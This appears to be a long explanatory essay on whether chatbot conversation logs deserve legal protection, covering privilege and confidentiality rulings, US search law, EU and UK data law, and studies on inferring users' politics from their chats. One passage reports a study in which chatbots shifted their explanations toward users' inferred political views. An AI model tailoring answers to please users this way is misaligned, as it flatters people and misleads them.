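Denise may not have made up her mind about the asylum centre when she opened the chat. She could ask for the best arguments in its favour, try out an objection she would be embarrassed to make in public, and throw away half the letter. Some people want the law to protect this kind of thinking aloud on any subject, including divorce and health. They find the label "political" too narrow and would rather model the rules on those for letters, library records and conversations with a lawyer or doctor.

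If all logs are protected as confidential communication, nobody has to decide which conversations are about politics, so the topic filters that work so poorly are unnecessary. This approach also works better for Denise's union agenda, because people have always named others in their letters, and the Royal Mail has never needed those people's consent to deliver them.

### Richards on intellectual privacy

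Much of the theory comes from the US legal scholar Neil Richards. In *Intellectual Privacy* (2008), he argues that free speech depends on protecting the records of what people read, think and say in private. Richards thinks privacy and free speech support each other here, because people need somewhere to develop ideas before they have anything worth saying in public, although the two often conflict in other cases, as when someone wants to stop a newspaper from printing a true story. His theory starts with freedom of thought and extends to private spaces, the right to read, and confidential communication. Denise's log involves all of these, since she was at home, reading what the chatbot told her about planning law and working on a draft she wasn't ready to show anyone.

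The theory depends on the claim that people read and ask questions less freely when they think someone is watching. That claim needs its own evidence, but American law has often accepted it for reading. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Nearly every state has a law that keeps library records confidential. In 1988 Congress restricted what video shops could disclose about their customers, after a newspaper had published a list of the videos rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. In 2002 Colorado's highest court stopped police from using a search warrant to find out what a customer had bought at the Tattered Cover, a Denver bookshop.

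These rules mostly depend on who holds the record. If Denise lived in the United States and borrowed a book on asylum law, the loan record would probably be confidential, but library statutes wouldn't cover her request for ChatGPT to summarise the same book. The chat log would also reveal more than the loan record, because it would show what she asked about the book and perhaps what she thought of it.

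### What Altman asked for

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of a special rule for chatbots. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting a court order to preserve users' chats in the *New York Times* copyright case, he called for "something like 'AI privilege'" and wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In a later interview reported by Quartz, he said that young people especially use ChatGPT as a therapist, and that OpenAI might have to produce those conversations in a lawsuit.

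OpenAI would benefit from such a rule because it would face fewer demands for users' chats, and people might confide more if they thought the law protected them. Business Insider reported that Altman had raised the idea earlier while promoting Thrive AI Health, a venture whose AI health coach depended on people sharing their health data. He may be right about the problem and still have a commercial reason to prefer a solution that restricts courts more than it restricts OpenAI.

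In *The “AI Privilege” Delusion*, White (2025) objected that chatbots aren't beings and that Altman shouldn't talk about them as if they were. This is a weak objection to confidentiality, since a library book isn't a being either. Peter Swire, a US privacy scholar, made a stronger objection in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*. He could imagine a privilege for a chatbot that clearly announced it was acting as a lawyer or doctor, but he called it a "very different proposal" to treat every chat like a psychiatric session. Swire's version might protect someone who asked a legal chatbot about a dismissal, but it wouldn't protect Denise's letter.

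### Privilege, confidentiality and loyalty

People who say that chats should be "private like a doctor's appointment" may mean any of several legal protections. Privilege means that a court can't demand the record. A duty of confidentiality means that whoever holds the record may not disclose it, though a court can usually order them to. A duty of loyalty means that the holder may not use the record against the person it came from. Each would treat Denise's letter differently:

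| | A court orders OpenAI to produce the letter | Her employer asks OpenAI for the letter | OpenAI uses the letter to choose her advertisements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | OpenAI can refuse | Depends on other law | Allowed |
| Confidentiality | OpenAI must comply | OpenAI must refuse | Allowed if the letter stays inside the company |
| Loyalty | OpenAI must comply | OpenAI must refuse if disclosure would hurt her | Forbidden if the use works against her |

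Altman conflates two of these in his comparison. In England, privilege covers what Denise tells her solicitor, but a judge can order her GP to give evidence about what she said at an appointment. Chats that were "like talking to a doctor" would therefore be confidential there but not privileged.

Loyalty is the newest of these ideas in privacy law. Richards and another US law professor, Woodrow Hartzog, have proposed it for companies that people trust with their data. It is the only one of the three that covers OpenAI's own use of the letter, but it is also the vaguest. A regulator would have to distinguish an advertisement for a planning solicitor, which might serve Denise's interests well, from one that played on a fear of newcomers, which probably wouldn't. The regulator would also have to find out how OpenAI chose the advertisement, and every rule about how data is used has this enforcement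 problem.

### Heppner and later rulings

American courts have so far refused to treat a chatbot as a lawyer, but several have protected people who used a chatbot to prepare a lawsuit.

Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, learned he was the target of a fraud investigation and used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 of these documents. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan let prosecutors read them. He believed no American court had ruled on the question before.

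Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found at least two of these elements missing. Claude is not a lawyer, and the conversations were not confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He thought the purpose of the conversations was a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

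Rakoff also refused to apply the work product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for litigation. In his view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents.

A provider could weaken the point about confidentiality by promising in its policy not to train on chats or hand them over voluntarily, but it couldn't change the fact that Claude isn't a lawyer. Rakoff quoted the legal scholar Ira Robbins, who argues that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional subject to discipline. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, called the ruling flawed and warned that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They asked whether a defendant who used an AI translator would keep the privilege.

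Other judges have disagreed with Rakoff about work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also from February 2026, a federal court in Michigan protected a plaintiff who had used AI tools to prepare the case without a lawyer. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the court reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so giving them information does not disclose it to an adversary. A federal court in Colorado took the same view of disclosure in March. In June a Texas judge privately examined one litigant's ChatGPT conversations and also sided with the Michigan court, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The Texas rule covers work done "by or for a party", so people who act without a lawyer's instructions can qualify more easily. The law firm Jones Walker also counts *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state case,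 among these decisions.

These rulings would matter to Denise if she sued the council and used ChatGPT to prepare. They wouldn't cover an ordinary letter of objection, or a conversation where she was only trying to decide what she thought. In January 2026 another judge in Manhattan found that users have no substantial privacy interest in ChatGPT conversations that they "voluntarily disclosed" to OpenAI and that OpenAI keeps in the normal course of business.

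OpenAI also failed when it argued for secrecy itself. Victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing the company over the conversations that the killer, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had with ChatGPT. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in northern California refused on 3 December 2026 to keep the logs sealed. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

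### What remains of the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for one. Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a company can lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in it, so police who get it from the company have not "searched" anything. The doctrine is based on two Supreme Court cases about limited records. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) concerned dialled telephone numbers. Applying the doctrine strictly to chatbots would leave logs with no constitutional protection.

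The court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to apply the doctrine to seven days of location records from a mobile phone company. Such records reveal far more than a deposit slip, and people who carry a phone can hardly avoid creating them. The court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had made Google use data from its Location History feature to identify phones near the scene. Six of the nine justices held that this was a search, although the police had looked at only about two hours of Chatrie's movements and he had chosen to switch the feature on.

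Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. She wrote that people don't make private information held by a company freely available to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She also pointed out that even two hours of data could show police who had attended a political rally.

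Denise's letter looks much more like an email or a document than a deposit slip. She can reopen it, she regards it as hers, and she doesn't expect OpenAI's staff to read it. A government lawyer could still argue that Google merely stores an email for its user, whereas Denise was writing to OpenAI's software. Kagan asked whether a user wants the company "to see or use" the information, and Denise does want the software to use her words. On balance, *Chatrie* makes it likely that courts will require a warrant for logs, but the Supreme Court has not decided this.

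The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, calls Kagan's passage on emails and documents a strong signal but "not the law yet", because the decision did not depend on it. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that Kagan's reasoning could extend to a person's Google searches. Pennsylvania's highest court had held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), which Fallon discusses, that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in those searches. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who cast the sixth vote, would drop the reasonable-expectation test and ask whether the government searched someone's "papers or effects". Denise's draft might be protected under that test too.

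Federal statute already requires a warrant for stored content, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes. But if other judges share Corley's doubts about whether the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, the constitutional question matters more. *Chatrie* limits only the government, so it doesn't stop a private opponent in a lawsuit from demanding a log. Police with a valid warrant can also still read one.

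Canadian law may reach a similar result. The Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) writes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that no privilege covers chats in Canada, but she sees a strong argument that the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects them from unreasonable search. She knows of no Canadian appeal court that has decided the question.

### Can a chatbot company keep a confidence?

A solicitor who gossips about clients can lose the right to practise, whereas OpenAI has no such licence and owes Denise no professional duty. This is a good argument against extending existing privileges to chatbots, but a weaker one against a duty of confidentiality. Postal and telephone companies must keep people's communications confidential even though they give no professional advice, and a legislature could impose the same duty on OpenAI.

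Letters are still an imperfect model, because the Royal Mail delivers a letter to somebody else, while OpenAI's software reads the user's message and replies. Someone who receives a letter can usually show it to others. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's ruling on the grounds that a chatbot takes part in the conversation, whereas the Michigan court treated it as a tool. Neither description settles whether the law should protect the log. Using a tool doesn't make a document privileged, as Rakoff observed of word processors, and doctors have to keep consultations confidential even though they take part in them.

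Threats are a harder problem. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 but did not alert the police. She opened another account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in December to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it lacks the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. Altman wants new law to give chats a therapist's confidentiality, while OpenAI's lawyers deny that the company has a therapist's duty to warn under current law. These positions are compatible, but a legislature that granted the confidentiality would have good reason to impose the duty as well.

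Supporters of confidentiality can accept an exception for threats, as therapists already do. But software, and sometimes staff, would then have to look for threats in everyone's conversations, which nobody does with sealed letters. Political anger would also set off false alarms. A user who typed that somebody ought to burn down a planned asylum centre might be planning a crime, but is much more likely to be venting after a bad council meeting. A company that feared lawsuits over missed warnings would probably report too many users like this. The exception would need to be limited to serious and specific threats, and the provider would still sometimes misjudge them.

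Privilege could also keep evidence from people harmed by a chatbot's user, a problem that Altman's comparison with lawyers and doctors obscures. The Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI of negligence, and Corley described ChatGPT's responses to the shooter as a central issue in their cases. If those conversations had been privileged, the families might have been unable to use the best evidence of what ChatGPT did. If the privilege belonged to the user, as it does to a lawyer's client, OpenAI could not invoke it against a user who wanted the log disclosed, but this might not help people whom the user had harmed. A duty of confidentiality avoids most of this problem, because a judge can order disclosure and withhold the parts that would be dangerous to publish, as Corley did with the advice on making weapons.

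## Do conversations reveal more than social media traces?

All three approaches assume that someone could work out a user's politics from a chatbot log. Many campaigners argue that logs reveal more than likes and posts on social media, because people confide in chatbots. If they are right, lawmakers have a reason to protect logs more strictly. Researchers have studied social media for well over a decade, but they have only recently obtained real chat histories from people whose politics they know.

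### Facebook likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers who had supplied details about themselves. They condensed the record of who had liked what into a smaller number of patterns, then used regression to predict people's traits from those patterns. The model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases.

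That figure means that, given a randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen Republican, the model would rank the two correctly 85% of the time. Labelling one person correctly is harder. If each party's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, the model would label about 77% of people correctly in an evenly split sample.

According to *Parsimonious data*, a single like can also predict how someone votes in a multiparty system, though this is less surprising if the like was for a politician's post. Chatbot logs contain no likes, so studies of what people write are a closer comparison.

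### Posts on Debate.org and Reddit

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could infer people's politics from their writing without extra training for the task. They used GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download.

Their first source was Debate.org, a website where two people argued for and against a proposition. They found 3,511 users who had named their party, 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats. These users had written 22,265 arguments in 23 categories, such as politics, religion and music.

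Reddit users don't usually declare a party, so the researchers picked 1,000 people from the forum r/Conservative and 1,000 from r/democrats whose comments other members generally approved of. They discarded everything these people had written in those two forums and collected up to 100 of each person's recent comments elsewhere on the site. They combined each person's comments in a given forum into one text. After cleaning the data, they had 1,992 people with about 23 texts each.

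They scored the models with F1, which combines two ways of being right. Suppose a model has to label 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats. It calls 90 people Republican, and 60 of them are. Its precision for Republicans (the share of its Republican labels that are correct) is 60 out of 90, or 0.67. Its recall (the share of actual Republicans that it finds) is 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either number is low:

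F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.63

The same calculation for Democrats gives 0.67, and the average across the two parties, called macro F1, is 0.65. With two groups of equal size, macro F1 is usually close to the share of correct labels, here 130 out of 200. Random guessing scores about 0.5.

Given only one text, GPT-4o did about as well as this hypothetical model. It scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534.

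The researchers then combined all the guesses about each person, first by majority vote. The models had also rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's least confident guesses were close to chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. So the researchers also tried giving confident guesses more weight, and taking a majority vote among only the most confident guesses for each person. This last method did best in 10 of 12 comparisons. The table shows GPT-4o's scores, with that method used for the whole-user scores.

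| | One non-political text | A user's non-political texts | A user's political texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate.org | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.750 |
| Reddit | 0.606 | 0.799 | 0.829 |

On Reddit, what people wrote in non-political forums revealed their party almost as well as what they wrote in political ones. A topic filter that removed every political forum from someone's history would therefore barely have reduced GPT-4o's accuracy. In a stricter test, the researchers used trained classifiers to remove anything that looked political from the non-political texts, and both models remained accurate.

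Some subjects were much more revealing than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from debates about religion, nearly as high as from debates about politics. It scored 0.698 from science and 0.687 from health, and lower from sport, music, fashion and films. A subject tended to be more revealing if people discussed it in language similar to political debate, or if many of the same people also argued about politics.

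Individual words also affected GPT-4o's confidence. In conversations about cars, it was more confident about texts containing "Tesla" than about texts containing "car", and "Taylor Swift" had a similar effect in conversations about music. The model didn't rely only on words that one party uses more. Republicans and Democrats used "abortion" about equally often in health debates, yet GPT-4o was especially confident about texts containing the word, presumably because of what people wrote about it.

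### How weak guesses add up

A guess that is right 62% of the time tells a provider little, but the provider can make one for every conversation. Suppose a model makes 25 guesses about someone, each with a 62% chance of being right, and its mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right if at least 13 of the guesses are right, which has a binomial probability of about 89%.

In practice, a model's mistakes are correlated. If Denise votes Conservative but helps to run her union branch, a model that treats union work as a sign of left-wing views will make the same mistake about every agenda she drafts, however many there are. Correlation quickly reduces the gain from combining guesses. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two guesses, 25 guesses contain about as much information as four independent ones (25 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.2) = 4.3), and the majority is right only about 70% of the time.

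Human guesses have the same problem. To check their Reddit labels, Lee and colleagues had five people read samples of users' comments and guess each user's side. Individually, the five were right 85% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 97% of the time, but it was right only 92%, presumably because some users were hard for everyone to classify.

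The amount of text still matters. Debate.org users had written only about six arguments each, which probably helps explain why combining guesses improved the score much less there than on Reddit. A chatbot log grows for as long as the provider keeps it, so deleting old conversations would make users' politics harder to guess and limit what a thief could steal.

### Committed partisans and everyone else

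Lee and colleagues studied people who had made their politics known, either by naming a party or by winning approval in a partisan forum. People with mild or mixed views would be harder to classify. The models also had to choose between two parties, so they would misclassify anyone who supports neither. If a population is 30% Republican, 30% Democratic and 40% neither, a model that labels 80% of the partisans correctly will be right about only 48% of the whole population. Britain has more than two parties with a serious following, so a two-way test is an even poorer guide to how well a model could guess Denise's vote.

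However, newer models have long overtaken both models in the study and could probably extract more from the same posts. The scores therefore probably understate what is possible with partisans and overstate it for everyone else.

The posts were also public, and the people who wrote them knew that strangers would read them. People mostly use chatbots to get something done, which affects how much political content their logs contain.

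### How much of a log is political

The largest count comes from *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), which analysed 4.30 million real conversations from three public collections and found politics in 3.9% of them. Zu defined politics broadly, counting courts, taxes and public services as well as parties and elections. A check against 3,000 hand-labelled messages also showed that the language model used to sort the messages was more likely to include a borderline message than to miss a political one.

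One of the collections, WildChat, comes from free ChatGPT services whose users agreed to let researchers collect and release their conversations. About 3.3% of these conversations were political, and only 4.8% of the political ones were about elections and voting. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used a narrower definition that left out passing mentions and counted 3.5% of 42,300 American WildChat conversations as political. Mireshghallah and colleagues had found only 0.7% for politics and religion together, so the share depends heavily on how researchers define and detect politics.

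Stated opinions are much rarer. Users explicitly stated a view of their own in 8.2% of WildChat's political conversations, or about one in 370 of all its conversations. Across the three collections, 64.7% of political messages asked for information, 13.0% asked for help with writing, 11.8% asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document, and 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued a point. The large share of information requests fits the German experiment by the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, where most people opened with a question.

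Zaman and Garimella found political views similarly scarce in complete ChatGPT histories. Of all messages, 34.5% contained personal information, but only 1.5% of those were about the user's political views, or about one message in 190 overall. Their classifier gave each message a single label, so it might have counted a message about a strike at the user's workplace only under "job and education". That was the most common category, with a quarter of all personal messages, and someone's job is also a clue to their politics.

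Even at WildChat's low rates, someone who had 500 conversations in a year would have about 16 political ones, and one or two containing a stated opinion. A single conversation might be enough for an employer looking for a troublemaker. Politics came up more often in longer WildChat conversations, appearing in 2.6% of those where the user wrote a single message and 12.4% of those where the user wrote 11 or more.

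Major events also change what people write. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, the share of Americans' political conversations containing a stated opinion rose by 8.5 percentage points. Zu found no clear change among users in other countries. If other elections have the same effect, logs are most revealing around elections, when political opponents are most interested in them.

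### Guesses from real chat histories

Zaman and Garimella also ran the most direct test of whether someone's vote can be predicted from their chat history. The 212 Indian participants who had donated their search and video histories told the researchers whether they had voted for the ruling party, the main opposition or another party in the 2024 general election. The researchers then had a language model predict their vote from each kind of record separately. Its F1 scores, weighted by group size, were 0.52 from ChatGPT histories, 0.46 from Google searches, 0.43 from YouTube searches and 0.29 from YouTube viewing.

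ChatGPT histories were the best source for guessing how people voted, but their score was only 0.52. Their lead of 0.06 over Google among 212 people amounts to roughly a dozen people and could easily be chance. The researchers filtered out users' descriptions of themselves, but the filter's instructions did not mention politics, so most stated political views were probably still there. Even so, the model was worse at guessing voting than any of the other five traits it tried. Religion was easier to guess from YouTube searches (0.83) than from ChatGPT (0.71), because people search YouTube for prayers and rituals.

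A small American study suggests that chatbots can infer some users' politics from everyday conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on subjects such as coursework, food and travel. The researchers then used two models to generate descriptions of each student's politics from their chat history. Students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Where the descriptions were accurate, the models' explanations of political topics also moved closer to the student's own views.

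However, a description can easily seem "somewhat accurate", because people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves. A paragraph about someone who values fairness but distrusts extremes would fit many students. The models also declined to guess about politics far more often than about personality. Jain and colleagues suspect this was because the students' messages contained fewer political clues.

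Chatbots can also read too much into clues. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who stated their views on a political topic, then asked the chatbots to place each user on a political scale from 0 to 10. The chatbots treated views on one question as signs of a general political identity. A chatbot could do the same with Denise's letter.

Personality is easier to study than politics because researchers can compare a model's guess with a standard questionnaire. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a model to classify them into three levels of each trait. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, the model was right up to 61% of the time, compared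 with 33% for guessing among three equal groups. It did better with longer histories, and its performance also varied by topic. For extraversion, it beat its baseline by 44% on conversations about relationships and personal reflection.

Two other studies allow a rough comparison with social media. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) found that GPT models' guesses about personality, based on people's Facebook updates, had an average correlation of 0.29 with what people reported about themselves. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) found an average correlation of only 0.126 when people chatted with a bot that behaved like an ordinary assistant, but 0.438 when the bot was told to draw out the user's personality.

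The studies used different people and methods, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that an ordinary chat may reveal less than a Facebook page, but one in which the bot asks the right questions may reveal more. A company that reads Denise's Facebook posts sees only what she chose to write, but a chatbot could ask her why the asylum centre bothers her, and she would probably think it was asking in order to help with her letter.

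### What ChatGPT remembers

Memory notes could make a user's politics easier to find, because they reduce months of conversation to a few lines about the person. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ACM Web Conference, studied 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data through the GDPR's right of access and donated it. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 memories about 65 of the users.

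ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without a request. The researchers identified requests by phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they would have missed any that people worded differently. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 95%, among 7,051 memory updates. So most people whose memories mention their politics probably never asked ChatGPT to record that information.

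About 7% of the memories contained special category data, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory. OpenAI's documentation indicates that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. Health was the most common kind of sensitive data, appearing in 61% of the sensitive memories, so political opinions appeared in at most about 4% of all memories. These figures are rough because Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the memories, and it agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time on average.

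Most of the memories were faithful to what people had written. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 77% as stated directly or paraphrased and 14% as reasonable inferences. The other 9% had weak support or none, although some may have come from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, which is harmless and probably right. But a user who asked for more articles like one by a far-right politician might be a supporter, a journalist or a worried neighbour, and a similar memory would be wrong about the journalist and the neighbour.

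Another user asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a character in a story, a more interesting job than travel writer. ChatGPT stored a note of the new job. It could presumably also store a fictional politician's opinions, and a person who later read only the note might not realise that the politician was invented.

### Private requests and public posts

The claim that people are more candid with chatbots is plausible, but none of these studies measured it for politics. They do offer some evidence about the effect of an audience. ShareChat, one of Zu's three collections, consists of conversations that users chose to publish through a link. Of its political conversations, 27.8% contained a stated opinion, compared with 8.2% in WildChat. Much of that gap may come from what people choose to share, but it also fits the idea that people state opinions more often when they want others to see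 them. Stated opinions are therefore probably more common in social media posts, while logs are more likely to contain views that someone would not post.

The difference matters most for people who keep quiet about politics. A chatbot log would reveal little new about an activist who posts about immigration every day. Denise may never mention the asylum centre on Facebook, where her colleagues would see it, so her log could be the only written record of what she thinks. Lee and colleagues studied people much more like the activist. Even if social media posts were better evidence on average, logs could still damage the privacy of people like Denise more than posts do.

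Logs also contain more text and more explanation than social media traces. Over two weeks, the students in Jain and colleagues' study averaged about 34,000 tokens each, or roughly 25,000 words including the chatbot's replies, while most Reddit comments are only a few words long. People asking for help tend to explain the problem. If Denise tells ChatGPT that she would welcome refugees in the town but thinks the site floods, a careful reader would know not to count her as an opponent of immigration. A like or a petition signature wouldn't include that explanation, so logs could sometimes protect people from wrong guesses about their views.

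Social media companies know whom someone follows, what they like and who their friends are. Kosinski and colleagues relied entirely on such data, which a company that runs only a chatbot doesn't have. But some providers have both. Jain and colleagues note that Meta's AI app tailors its answers using people's activity on Facebook and Instagram, and that Google's Gemini can draw on their search history. Which source is more revealing matters less for those companies, because they can combine the two.

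Logs are also noisier, which could mislead both software and people. About a quarter of the political messages in Zu's data asked for help with writing or processing a document, and the text in these messages may not express the user's own view. A student may have to defend a policy she hates in a class debate, and a press officer may write speeches for a party he votes against. Users also make some requests for someone else, and some requests come from another person using the account. People joke and post ironically on social media, but they seldom write several paragraphs there in earnest support of something they oppose. More text doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because a press officer's log might contain hundreds of speeches for a party he doesn't support.

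No published study seems to have compared chat logs and social media posts from the same people as evidence of their politics. Zaman and Garimella came closest, but they used searches and viewing histories instead of posts. In a proper test, researchers would ask a few thousand people, including non-voters and people with mixed views, to donate both kinds of record and report whether and how they voted. They would then give the same model equal amounts of text from each source and count the people whose politics it could identify from their chat logs but not from their posts.

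Until someone runs that test, the claim that conversations reveal more is reasonable for people who keep their politics off social media, but unproven for everyone else. Accuracy is therefore a weak argument for protecting logs more strictly than posts. Campaigners have a better argument, which is that Denise never chose to show her drafts to other people, as she would have with a Facebook post.

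## Does European and UK law already cover inferred opinions?

If OpenAI's software labelled Denise "interested in immigration control", the label would count as special category data in both the EU and the UK, even if it was wrong. The law is much less clear about opinions that someone could infer from her log but nobody has. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has moved towards protecting those opinions too. The UK regulator generally doesn't count them as special category data unless the inference is fairly certain.

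### How Article 9 works

Article 9 bans companies from processing data "revealing" someone's political opinions or trade union membership, with ten exceptions. "Processing" covers almost anything a company can do with data, so it includes storing Denise's letter as well as analysing it.

The GDPR doesn't define "political opinions". Support for a party clearly qualifies. Denise's objection to one asylum centre probably does too, because asylum is a contested national issue and she is trying to influence a public decision. A company could argue, though, that her objection concerns only a planning dispute.

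Most of the ten exceptions are of little use to a chatbot provider. One lets Denise's union keep a list of its own members, but it doesn't let OpenAI keep her branch agenda. Another covers legal claims, so OpenAI could keep a log it needed for a lawsuit. The exception for substantial public interest applies only where a law sets out the details. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 does this for preventing and detecting unlawful acts, which could cover some abuse detection. It also does this for registered political parties, which doesn't help a chatbot company.

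For most other purposes, a provider needs explicit consent. When a business asked about using ChatGPT to draft replies to its clients, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote that a consent request must specify the kind of special category data, and that updating a privacy policy isn't enough. A chatbot provider can't know what a user will mention, so its request would probably have to list politics, religion, health, sex life and every other category in Article 9.

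In the same advice, the ICO accepts that a business won't always have an exception ready when people volunteer special category data without prompting. The business should handle the data sensitively and check as soon as possible whether it needs to keep them. If it does, it should find an exception, and if it doesn't, it should delete them. The ICO says this may apply to inferred data as well. However, it was advising a firm whose clients might mention an injury. A chatbot provider routinely receives unprompted disclosures and normally keeps them until the user deletes them, so it would struggle to argue that they are occasional and unexpected.

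### From a partner's name to a pharmacy order

National courts in the EU send the Court of Justice questions about EU law, and its answers bind courts in every member state. In three rulings between 2022 and 2024, the Court interpreted Article 9 much more broadly than many companies had.

*OT* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required people who ran publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. An ethics commission published declarations online, and the head of an environmental organisation refused to file one. A partner's name is not sensitive by itself, but together with the declarant's name it usually shows whether the declarant lives with a man or a woman. The court held that publishing such names was processing special category data, because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from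 them.

The ruling in *OT* probably applies even more easily to politics. Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions, which seems to require a less direct link than "concerning", the word it uses for sex life and sexual orientation. But the inference in *OT* was close to certain, so the ruling doesn't show whether Article 9 also covers weaker inferences.

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, is closer to the chatbot situation. Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop linking people's Facebook accounts to their activity on other websites and apps unless they consented. The German court that referred the case asked about visits to dating apps, health sites and the websites of political parties. The Court of Justice held that Article 9 applies if Meta's processing allows sensitive information to be revealed about the user or anyone else, whether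 or not the information is correct and whether or not Meta was looking for it. Denise's agenda is therefore a problem for OpenAI because of what it reveals about her colleagues as well as about her.

The court also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and can't separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set "if it contains at least one sensitive data item". This is the best legal support for the campaigners' view that one political remark can make a whole log sensitive. For example, the ban could well cover an entire conversation in which Denise asked for a soup recipe to serve at her union branch meeting.

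Meta had argued that some of the data were already public. The court replied that the exception for data "manifestly made public" requires a clear act by someone who means to reach the general public. Visiting a website doesn't meet that standard, and clicking a "like" button meets it only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show the click to an unlimited number of people. Having a private chat clearly doesn't meet it, but publishing a conversation through a link might, if the user understood that strangers could read it.

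Publishing one statement doesn't make a person's other data on the subject public. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the court held that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Meta to process other data about it. If the council publishes Denise's letter, OpenAI still can't treat her drafts as public.

In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, the court held that data can count as sensitive even when the inference drawn from it is only probable. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a rival sued, arguing that the pharmacist needed customers' explicit consent to handle their orders. The court held that a customer's name, delivery address and choice of medicine were together health data, even though the customer might be buying for a relative. Its advocate general had advised the opposite because he thought such conclusions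 too hypothetical.

This ruling may be the most important of the three for chatbots. The pharmacist needed the data only to send out the orders, not to learn about anyone's health. OpenAI could say the same about Denise, since it can't improve her letter without reading it. But Article 9 has an exception for health care, which a pharmacist can often use, and none for helping people write letters.

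### The Austrian postal service's party scores

Unlike those three cases, the case of Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, involved a company that set out to estimate people's politics. From 2017 it used an algorithm to estimate people's party sympathies from social and demographic data, and it sold addresses to organisations for targeted mailings. The company argued that its scores were statistical projections, like those on election night, and not information about any particular person's views. The Austrian courts disagreed and treated the scores as special category data.

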